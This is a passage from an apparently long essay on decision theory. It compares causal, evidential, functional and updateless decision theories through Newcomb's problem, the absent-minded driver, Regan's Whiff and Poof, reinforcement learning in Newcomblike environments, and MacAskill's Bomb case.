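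James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002. He agreed that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying those acts, and said that CDT doesn't require agents to have such beliefs. But he thought that people do form them while deliberating, and couldn't decide without them. In his view, these beliefs seem paradoxical only because they are self-fulfilling, since becoming confident that you will do something is part of how you come to do it. He also rejected the betting argument because he thought it relied on a mistaken account of how to measure belief. In 2016, Alan Hájek also rejected the main arguments for Levi's claim, and held that people can rationally assign probabilities to their options while they deliberate.

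The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) goes further in *Prediction and Decision*, a paper for the Aristotelian Society, and argues that people can be certain of what they will decide and still have to decide it. She distinguishes the question of whether you will do something from the question of whether to do it, and argues that answering the first doesn't answer the second. Someone who asks whether they will lose a match looks for evidence, such as how good the opponent is, while someone who asks whether to lose it looks for reasons in favor of losing.

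In one of her examples, a person is considering whether to adopt a child. A friend who knows them well is confident that they will, and they trust the friend's judgment, so they are certain that they will adopt. But they haven't made the decision, because they don't yet see the reasons as clearly as the friend expects them to. As they come to see the reasons, they don't need to forget the prediction, and may only become more impressed by how well the friend knows them.

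Hieronymi concedes that it is usually unreasonable to deliberate about something that our efforts can't affect. But she denies that being certain of an outcome means our efforts can't affect it. A person may have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever they do, which leaves them uncertain of the outcome but with nothing to decide. In the adoption case, the person is certain of the outcome only because they are certain how they will decide.

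If she is right, an agent's knowledge of its own choice doesn't cause the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant note that people who know they will take the $10 can still reason about taking the $5. They might think, "I'd have to be blind to do that," but they would still expect to end up with less money. The formal agent takes the $5 because it believes something absurd about taking the $10. The chicken rule prevents this by keeping the agent from knowing its choice in advance. People seem to manage even when they do know, and Demski and Garrabrant don't think anyone yet understands how.

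### What the need for alternatives leaves open

Hieronymi accepts that deciding always involves alternatives, because deciding means answering a yes-or-no question. But she thinks the rejected alternative can be little more than the answer "no". Someone working out whether twice two is four rules out that answer without picturing a world in which twice two is something else. Similarly, a parent can decide to reassure a child without imagining a future in which they don't.

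That seems right when the reasons for one option settle the matter. It is not enough in Newcomb's problem, where the dispute is about what would be in the box if the agent chose differently. The agent has to assign a value to each option, and that value depends on what the agent holds fixed.

The need for alternatives therefore doesn't favor any particular criterion. CDT's formula requires a value for every a, just as FDT's does. Suppose two programs find box B visibly full. One follows CDT, compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and takes both boxes. The other follows FDT, compares $11,000 with $990,010, and takes one. Each selects the output that its formula ranks highest, and more careful deliberation wouldn't make them agree, because the formulas differ.

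Someone who accepts conclusion (d), that whatever the best program outputs is right, can also accept that a program faces an act-level question, and would say that the right answer is the best program's output. A defender of conclusion (c), that an act has no separate grade, might reply that comparing the options is just part of the procedure and that we should grade it along with the rest. But the five-and-ten problem makes that reply hard to maintain. Yudkowsky's alphabetical agent would take the $10 because a computer sorts "$10" ahead of "$5". The choice is right because $10 is more than $5, even though the agent's method is worthless.

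Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which it is harder to say whether the output was right. A human and a program running UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The program can simulate the human perfectly. The human doesn't know how UDT works, but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, and writes 9, expecting the program to foresee this and adjust. The program does, and writes 1. With the human's 9 held fixed, no other number would have earned the program anything, but the human wrote 9 only because of how a program like this one would respond.

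## When do the best act and the best program agree?

In the number game, a program that foresees that the human will write 9 can do no better than write 1. But if the program always wrote 9, and the human knew this, the human's best reply would be to write 1, and the program would win $9. So a program that always writes the best number is not the best program to run. In most decisions, such as whether to water a lawn, the situation the program faces doesn't depend on what anyone expects it to do. In such cases, a program that always takes the best act is also the best program, as a short proof shows.

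### A proof for ordinary decisions

Write P(o) for the chance that the program observes o, π(o) for the act that policy π pairs with o, and EU(a given o) for the expected utility of act a after observing o. The proof needs three assumptions:

- P(o) is the same for every policy.
- The program runs only once, so the agent uses only one entry in its table.
- EU(a given o) doesn't depend on what the policy says about other observations.

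A policy's average utility is then:

V(π) = Σ P(o) × EU(π(o) given o)

Each entry in the policy appears in only one term of the sum, and no policy can change the weights P(o), so each term can be maximized separately. The total is therefore largest when the policy pairs each observation with the best act. Replacing a worse act with the best one raises the total by P(o) times the difference in their values.

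Suppose a sensor reports a dry lawn 30% of the time and a damp one 70% of the time. Watering a dry lawn is worth 8 and leaving it alone is worth 2. Watering a damp lawn is worth 6 and leaving it alone is worth 10. The four possible policies have these averages:

| | If damp, leave it | If damp, water it |
|---|---|---|
| If dry, water it | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| If dry, leave it | 7.6 | 4.8 |

Watering a dry lawn adds 1.8 to the average, whatever the program does with a damp one. But in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, taking the $1,000 beside an empty box can add $10 or $990, depending on what the program does when the box is full.

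The proof doesn't cover observations that have no chance of occurring. If the sensor can't report snow, an instruction to flood the lawn in response to snow doesn't make a program any worse. The best program may therefore include a bad act that it will never perform.

The best act and the best program also agree when the program runs many times, as long as it remembers everything it has seen and done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call this perfect recall and cite a standard theorem that, under this condition, a plan is best at the outset if and only if no change to it looks better at any point the agent reaches while carrying it out.

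Counterfactual mugging, the puzzle in which Omega tosses a coin and may ask for $100, violates the third assumption. The coin is fair whatever the AI's policy is, and the AI makes only one choice. But what the AI receives on tails depends on what its policy would have it do on heads, so the best policy includes paying.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates a learning agent to find out what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its real act is the same, and −1 if it isn't. The value of the act therefore depends on how the agent would respond to a history it hasn't had.

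### A predictor who reads the program

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the policy affects what the program observes, so the weights in the sum are no longer fixed. Over 100 typical games with the predictor who is right 99% of the time, two of the possible policies do as follows:

| Policy | Games with B full | Games with B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B only if it is full, otherwise take both | 99, worth $1,000,000 each | 1, worth $1,000 | $990,010 |
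| Always take both | 1, worth $1,001,000 | 99, worth $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Changing the response to a full box from "B only" to "both" adds $1,000 to every game in which the box is full, but cuts the number of those games from 99 to 1. An agent that compares its options after seeing the million will count the $1,000 and ignore the 98 games in which the box would no longer be full, because they can't affect what is in front of it now. Its calculation is correct, and so is the one that counts every game. In a thought experiment called Bomb, an agent that follows the best policy loses its life instead of $1,000.

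The predictor doesn't have to be very reliable for the policies to differ in this way. If she is right with probability q, the averages are:

- B only if full, otherwise both: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000
- always both: (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000

The first is larger whenever q is above 1000/1999, or about 50.03%. The predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

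When box B is opaque, the program observes the same thing in every game, so its policy specifies only one choice. One-boxing averages q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing averages (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000, so one-boxing is the better policy if q is above 50.05%. EDT evaluates the acts using these same averages, so the act it ranks highest is the one the best policy specifies. CDT still ranks two-boxing higher because it holds the contents of the box fixed. EDT and CDT therefore disagree about what value to assign to the act, even though the agent has learned nothing that a planner wouldn't have known.

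### Separate nodes for the act and the rule

A causal graph represents a situation as a set of nodes, with arrows from causes to their direct effects. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use a version that gives each variable a second node for the mechanism behind it. The agent's act is a node D, and its decision rule, which determines how it responds to what it observes, is a separate node D̃. For the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, the main arrows are:

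```
decision rule → act → payoff
decision rule → predictor's method → prediction → payoff
```

The transparent version has another arrow from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before choosing.

CDT evaluates an act by setting D directly, which cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. Setting D̃ instead changes both the act and the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues use this difference to classify theories. They call a theory "updateful" if it evaluates acts given what the agent has observed, and "updateless" if it evaluates decision rules without using the observation.

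| Theory | Opaque Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, B full | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| EDT | B only | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | B only | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | B only | B only | defect |
| Updateless EDT | B only | B only | cooperate |
| FDT | B only | B only | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem but still defects against a copy, because it evaluates a physical change to one program's policy, which wouldn't affect the other program. FDT evaluates what would follow if the two programs' shared source code compiled differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet explain how an agent could, even in principle, discover such consequences by observation or experiment.

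Evaluating rules instead of acts doesn't by itself change the verdict on the transparent version. Suppose an agent sees that box B is full and uses that information to compare rules. "Always take both" leads to $1,001,000 and "take only B if it is full" leads to $1,000,000, so the agent takes both boxes. To act as it would have committed itself to act beforehand, the agent also has to set aside what it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that it might be most natural to think of all these theories as ranking rules, some using the observation and some not.

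This weakens the identity argument. Even if its conclusion (c) is true and we can't grade an act separately from the program that produced it, we would still have to decide whether to grade the program by its average over all the games or by its results in games where the box is full. The two methods favor different programs. A causal decision theorist could accept (c) and still prefer the program that takes both boxes.

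The graph also gives the act a separate value, because one can set D without changing D̃. A defender of (c) might object that no program produces an act set this way. MacDermott and colleagues describe the experiment that would measure the act's value. Someone assigns acts at random to similar agents, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen, which means overriding their programs from outside. The experiment would show that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more to an agent whose program is overridden, but not what an agent earns if its own program takes both.

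Graphs also help identify problems that make no sense. Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, and the agent takes box B alone if and only if it is empty. Every forecast will then be wrong, so nobody can reliably predict this agent. In the graph, the arrows would form a loop from the prediction to the act and back. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the agent's rule. A forecast of how the agent would respond to a full box can be accurate whatever the rule is.

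### The absent-minded driver

The best act and the best plan can seem to differ even without a predictor, if the agent can't remember what it has done. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he takes neither he will spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

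If he can't randomize, his best plan is to continue at every exit, which is worth 1. A plan to leave would take him off at the first exit, which is worth 0. But when he reaches an exit, he realizes he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving would be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon the plan. His preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing unexpected, because he always knew he would reach an exit.

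Randomizing improves the plan. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is:

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, for an average of 4/3. The temptation to change the plan remains, however. A driver who follows this plan night after night reaches the first exit every time and the second on two-thirds of his trips. When he finds himself at an exit, the chance that it is the first one is therefore 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He might then reconsider p as follows:

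3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The driver's expected payoff is highest when p, his probability of continuing, is 1/3. It is then 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. But a driver who uses 1/3 at every exit will average only 1. The calculation applies the new p to his choices from now on, but the 3/5 probability that he is at the first exit is based on the old p. Piccione and Rubinstein show that a driver who reconsiders in this way will have no reason to change p only if it is already 4/9, which gives an average payoff of about 1.19.

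Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the two stages do differ, but that there is no paradox. Their approach is to vary only the choice at the present exit. The driver assumes that he will follow the plan if he comes to another exit, and that he followed it if he has already passed one. With p at 2/3, his options are worth:

- leaving now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
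- continuing now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. This isn't a coincidence. For any p, continuing instead of leaving gains 4 − 3p at the first exit and loses 3 at the second. The driver reaches the second exit p times for every time he reaches the first, so the chances of being at each are 1 / (1 + p) and p / (1 + p). On average, continuing gains:

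[(4 − 3p) − 3p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The slope of V(p) is 4 − 6p, so the gain from changing one act is zero exactly where the plan is best, at p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in every problem of the kind they study, there is no gain from changing one act of the best plan.

In a mechanised graph, the driver has one decision rule with arrows to two acts, one at each exit. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) defines absent-mindedness by this pattern. Aumann and colleagues evaluate a change to one of the acts, while the planner in the bar evaluates a change to the rule. Their result matters to the identity argument because it shows that the best program's acts can meet an act-level standard, even though the program runs twice and the driver doesn't treat his choice at one exit as controlling his choice at the other.

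### The limits of this agreement

In a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai observed that every plan that is best at the start passes Aumann and colleagues' test, but that some plans that pass aren't the best. If the driver can't randomize, no plan passes. A driver who always continues would do better to leave now, for an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1, and a driver who always leaves would do better to continue now and leave at the next exit. Always continuing is still the best available plan. Dai wondered why the driver shouldn't just remember or recalculate the best plan and follow it, as UDT recommends, without using a probability of being at the first exit.

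The test also requires a particular way of assigning that probability. The 3/5 comes from counting exits, so a trip on which the driver reaches both exits counts twice. Philosophers call this "thirding", after a puzzle about a sleeper who forgets having been awake. "Halving" gives every trip equal weight and divides that weight among the exits reached on the trip. The driver leaves at the first exit on a third of his trips and reaches both on the other two-thirds, so by halving he has a 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 chance of being at the first exit. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he would abandon the plan.

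A driver who follows EDT needs to halve instead. He supposes that whatever p he chooses now is the p he uses at every exit. If he halves, the expected payoff is 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar, and he keeps to 2/3. If he counts exits, it becomes (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. A commenter on Dai's post worked this out and explained that it goes wrong because the formula counts twice any trip that reaches both exits, although the driver receives only one payoff for it.

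| How the driver reconsiders | Continue with probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan made in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT with thirding, varying only the present act | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with halving | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Vary the present and later acts, with beliefs about earlier ones fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study general versions of the two combinations that agree with the plan. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, don't think agreeing with the plan is a requirement, and they defend the figure of 0.53. They argue that a driver who reaches an exit learns that he isn't already on the road to the disastrous area, and that this changes his best choice. On their view, he should be neither surprised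 nor embarrassed that his best choice differs from his plan, though drivers who choose this way still do worse on average.

The agreement can also fail with other kinds of forgetting. The usual analysis assumes that if the driver can't rule out being at the first exit when he is at the second, he also can't rule out being at the second when he is at the first. Board drops this assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a case where the best plan fails the act-level test.

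Where the test does apply, it may be easier to use than a direct search for the best plan. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), deciding whether any strategy reaches a given average is NP-complete, even approximately, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper therefore looks for strategies that no CDT agent would want to change at a single point, which existing optimization methods are better suited to finding. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that such strategies always exist, even with several players. However, they may be far from the best, because a curve's slope is zero at the top of a low hill as well as the highest one.

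### Predictors who run copies

The driver's problem is closely related to Newcomb's. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast by running a copy of the agent, and the copy can't tell that it is a copy. Then an agent looking at the two boxes, like the driver, doesn't know which of two decisions it is making. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate what CDT recommends if the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and loses $1,000 if the agent is the original, for an average gain of $499,500. A causal decision theorist can therefore take one box while still holding that only effects matter.

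The reasoning could extend to an agent that already sees a full box, if the predictor makes her forecast by showing a full box to a simulated copy of the agent. The million in front of the agent might then be part of the simulation, and leaving the $1,000 behind might cause the real box to be full.

Cooper and colleagues also describe a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the box at random, and on tails, she runs a copy and fills the box if and only if the copy takes one box. Thirding gives the agent a 1/3 chance of being the copy and halving gives it a 1/4 chance. With the usual prizes, both lead to one-boxing, but with a smaller prize the choice between them matters. Suppose the opaque box holds either $2,500 or nothing:

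- The one-boxing policy averages 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875.
- The two-boxing policy averages 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625.
- With thirding, one-boxing gains 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $167.
- With halving, it loses 3/4 × $1,000 − 1/4 × $2,500 = $125.

Only the agent that uses thirding follows the better policy. This fits an earlier result in the driver literature that CDT with thirding never rules out the best policy when the environment depends on the agent only through exact copies. Conitzer reaches a similar conclusion in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* about games in which the payoffs from separate decisions add up.

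Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) dealt with exact copies, and Cooper and colleagues ask how far the method extends beyond them. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason very similarly, though Theodora is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora behaves exactly as if she ran three copies of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did and otherwise did the opposite, although she doesn't actually simulate anyone. Dorothea can therefore reason as if she might be one of those copies.

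Not every kind of dependence has such a model. Cooper and colleagues develop a more general method that works whenever the other party's behavior changes smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behavior jumps at some value of p, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs about being a copy will make CDT agree with the best policy. Even when the method works, CDT may permit other policies as well as the best one.

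The method also requires the agent to believe that it might be inside someone else's prediction, which is hard to accept if the predictor only read the code or studied past behavior. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway, because the prediction matches everything it does. FDT avoids this uncertainty by treating the agent as determining both the prediction and the physical act at once, whereas in the simulation approach the agent affects only one of them.

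### Whiff and Poof

The best act can also fall short when several agents are choosing. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) contains the standard example. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and can't communicate. The value of the result depends on which of them push:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

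If neither agent pushes, each has done the best thing available given what the other did, because pushing alone would have reduced the total value from 6 to 0. Both have satisfied act-utilitarianism, but they could have produced 10 if both had pushed.

Regan proved that every theory that grades only acts has a problem of this kind. Suppose there were a theory that always permits at least one act, whatever other people do, and guarantees that those who satisfy it achieve the best result they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. A simplified version of the proof goes like this:

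1. If neither person pushes, they can't both have satisfied the theory, because together they could have produced 10. At least one of them, say Whiff, has therefore acted wrongly.
2. The theory must permit Whiff to do something when Poof doesn't push. Since not pushing is wrong, it must permit pushing.
3. If Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't, Whiff has satisfied the theory and the result is 0.
4. Whiff could have produced 6 by not pushing, so the theory doesn't guarantee the best result after all.

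Regan concluded that a satisfactory theory has to be partly about how people decide. His own criterion of rightness includes a decision procedure, which requires each person to find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do their part in the best plan for that group.

The theorem is a serious objection to anyone who expects a standard for acts to guarantee good joint results. But it doesn't support conclusion (c), because we can still grade Whiff's act separately. Given that Poof didn't push, not pushing was the better act.

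Grading programs instead of acts solves the problem only in some cases. If Whiff and Poof run the same program, the best program pushes, because its two runs produce 10 instead of 6. A CDT agent that treats the other's choice as independent will push only if it assigns a probability q above 3/8 to the other pushing, since only then is 10q greater than 6(1 − q). But if two engineers write the programs separately, and neither program can read the other, they face the same problem as Whiff and Poof. If both install programs that don't push, neither engineer can improve the result alone.

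A single forgetful agent can get stuck in the same way. Piccione and Rubinstein describe someone who makes one choice, forgets it, and then makes another. The two choices need to match, and one matching pair is better than the other. If the agent plans on the inferior pair, changing only one choice makes the result even worse, so an agent that reconsiders one act at a time will always keep the plan.

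### What agents learn from their own acts

Many learning programs estimate how good each act is and gradually learn to prefer the acts they rate highest. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens to these programs when rewards depend on the policy as well as the act. They used self-driving cars to show how this might arise. Suppose a car tests careful and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day, and other drivers don't know which style it is using. The test will probably favor careful driving, because it prevents accidents and adds little time to journeys. But if every car of that type is careful and people know it, other drivers will cut in front of them, making journeys slower and removing some of the safety benefit.

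Bell and colleagues' main theorem concerns ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes is the best one available, given that the environment is responding to that policy. They proved that if a learner eventually takes the acts it rates highest, and its ratings are accurate for any policy it settles on, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains either 10 or nothing and the other box contains 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability that the agent one-boxes. An agent that always one-boxes gets 10. If it occasionally experiments by taking both boxes, it usually gets 15, because the predictor responds to the agent's policy, not the individual choice. The agent then raises its estimate of the value of two-boxing and takes both boxes more often, so the predictor fills the opaque box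 less often. The only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which yields 5.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities a person will be in and goes there. Bell and colleagues assume that Death knows the probabilities in the person's policy but can't foresee the result of a random choice. Choosing each city half the time is then both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that always favors one act, apart from occasional experiments, can't choose evenly between the cities, so it never settles on any policy. A coordination game with the same structure as Whiff and Poof, where the matching choices are worth 2 and 1, has three ratifiable policies: always choosing the better act, always choosing the worse one, and a mixture of the two.

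Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but that some learners can't reach one. They tested learners that choose better-rated acts more often and become less random over time. In an uneven version of Death in Damascus, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners reliably found this policy if their randomness decreased slowly enough. They also played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy as their own, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. In that game they didn't appear to settle on any policy. Bell and colleagues suspected that they never would, but had no proof.

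The theorem applies to learners that rate acts. Bell and colleagues noted earlier work in which the learner rated whole policies instead and usually came to prefer the policy with the highest average reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that compares policies directly. The agent is designed for situations where it can't assign a probability to every possible environment, and it picks the policy with the highest guaranteed average reward.

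They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average winnings are:

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

The expected payoff changes at a rate of 20α − 11 as p increases, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is best when it is below. At 0.55, every value of p gives the same expected payoff. In simulations averaged over 1,000 games, the agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

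The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it didn't have to learn them. Its caution about worst cases made no difference, because it had no uncertainty about the environment. It took one box because it was comparing policies, and a CDT agent with the same information would have taken both.

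## Are acts and procedures two questions or one?

People who grade policies and people who grade acts disagree over only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but the agent's life can be at stake in Bomb, a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Bomb is the hardest test for conclusion (d), that whatever the best program outputs is right.

### Bomb

You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take Left, you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would choose. If the simulation took Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if it took Left, she put nothing there. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices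 again.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your decision function returned "Left" here, it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, and the box would almost certainly have been empty. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that people who are certain what situation they are in and what each act would lead to should choose the act with the best result. He thinks every plausible theory has to respect this principle, since we only need expected utilities when something is uncertain.

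The case for taking Left depends on averages. Let D be the sum of money whose loss the agent would consider as bad as burning to death, and let e be the predictor's error rate. If she forecasts how the agent would respond to a visible bomb, the two possible responses have these average costs:

- take Left: e × D
- take Right: (1 − e) × $100

With e at 10⁻²⁴, taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than about $10²⁶. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, and who valued every risk at that rate, would put D at $10 million. For this person, a policy of taking Left costs $10⁻¹⁷ on average, and one of taking Right costs almost $100. But if the predictor erred more than about once in 100,000 cases, taking Right would be the better policy for them, and FDT would recommend it, as CDT does. FDT's advice about a bomb in plain view therefore depends on how rarely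 such bombs appear, although the bomb is equally deadly either way.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that the description doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. UDT then recommends paying the $100, as MacAskill does. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity with a version called Bomb*, in which the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left and doesn't have to use a simulation.

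MacAskill's version does include a simulation, so someone might defend taking Left on the grounds that they could be the simulated person. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) attributes a similar reply about Newcomb's problem to many supporters of FDT. Suppose that the simulation sees a bomb too, and that the agent follows CDT but isn't sure which of the two it is. What it should do turns out to depend on what it was already disposed to do:

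- If its policy is to take Right, the simulation and the original will both almost always see a bomb, so it gives each possibility a probability of ½. Switching to Left would save the original $100 if the agent is the simulation, and kill it if it is the original. It takes Right.
- If its policy is to take Left, the original will almost never see a bomb. An agent that sees one can be nearly certain that it is the simulation, and that choosing Right would put a real bomb in front of an original who would take it. It takes Left.

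Both policies therefore support themselves. Cooper and colleagues found more generally that CDT with beliefs of this kind can permit inferior policies along with the best one. An agent that takes Left for this reason still judges the act by its effects, so its choice does not support (d).

Demski defended FDT's answer without relying on simulations. He compared the person facing the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favor, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, so it implies that the situation could have turned out differently, and Demski thinks we should count those other outcomes. He holds that anyone stating a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, which he calls the problem's construction, and that we should judge agents by how well they deal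 with the construction as a whole.

The comparison with gambling is imperfect because a gambler whose dice have landed has nothing left to decide, while the person facing the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski's position has a closer parallel in game theory. He describes UDT as what remains if we drop subgame optimality, the requirement that a strategy be the best one from every point in the game onward, including points that players will almost never reach. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026) likewise argues that decision theory shades into game theory when predictors forecast responses to hypothetical situations. It compares FDT's odd-looking choices to refusing to pay a blackmailer. A reputation for refusing is valuable because it prevents threats, but someone who is threatened anyway gains nothing by refusing.

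### Grading everything by its effects

MacAskill thinks we can recognize the value of being a certain kind of agent without approving of what that agent does with the bomb. He distinguishes direct theories from indirect ones, such as Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, which judges sets of rules directly, by their consequences, and acts indirectly, by whether they conform to the best rules. Conclusion (d) is also an indirect theory, with programs in place of rules. MacAskill prefers to judge everything directly. Under his global CDT, the right act, the right disposition and the right decision procedure are each the one with the best expected effects.

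In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. This can happen if other people can tell what someone is like, or if future opportunities depend on having cooperated before. Similarly, if an engineer could install a program before the predictor in Bomb examined it, global CDT would recommend a program that takes Left. It would still count taking Left as a mistake if the program later faced a bomb. MacAskill doesn't call this rational irrationality, because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both.

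If premise 2 of the identity argument is true, however, the act is the program's output. Demski pointed out that a global theory can also grade an algorithm's output on a particular input. By that measure "Left" is the best output in Bomb, because the simulation would have returned it as well. Global CDT then seems to give one event two grades. MacAskill could reply that the act and the algorithm's answer to this input are different things, because the act happens once, in front of the boxes, while the answer also appears in the simulation. In the same way, a misprint that appears in every copy of a book differs from an ink blot on one copy. Someone who accepts premise 2 for this agent on this occasion still has to choose which of the two to grade.

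More awkwardly, a disposition's grade under global CDT depends on when someone assigns it. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem relied on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT would recommend two-boxing at any later time, however far in advance the agent planned. Schmied makes a related objection using counterfactual mugging with a coin whose result could never have been different. Suppose the "coin" is whether the millionth digit of π is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit expects to do better if it is disposed to pay. Once it learns that it has lost the toss, that disposition can only cost it $100, so CDT recommends getting rid of the disposition.

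Schmied counts this as a failure of global CDT, because agents can't form good dispositions in advance for problems they never anticipated. A causal decision theorist can reply that a disposition is worth having only while it might still help. Either way, which disposition is best under global CDT depends on the time at which it is evaluated.

Schwarz also separates the two questions in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know you will never be in a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers probably wouldn't have threatened someone who refuses. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He grants that agents known to follow FDT receive fewer threats, and that it makes sense for an engineer to consider this when deciding what to build.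 But he doesn't think the engineer's choice determines which act is rational.

He also denies that the engineer's answer is always FDT. In a case he calls Procreation, you know that having children would make you miserable, and you have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having them. But your father made his decision long ago, so a program installed in you today would have better effects if it led you not to have children. An engineer who accepted (d) and judged programs by their effects would therefore reject FDT's advice here.

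Schwarz proposes that engineers could often get the behavior they want by changing what the agent cares about. In his prisoner's dilemma, two clones get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that clone goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each clone cares equally about both sentences. If the other clone stays silent, their sentences total two years if it stays silent too and ten if it confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. A CDT agent with these values can stay silent without acting wrongly by its own standard, so the right act and the useful procedure agree. Schwarz acknowledges that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

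### Two principles that can't both be true

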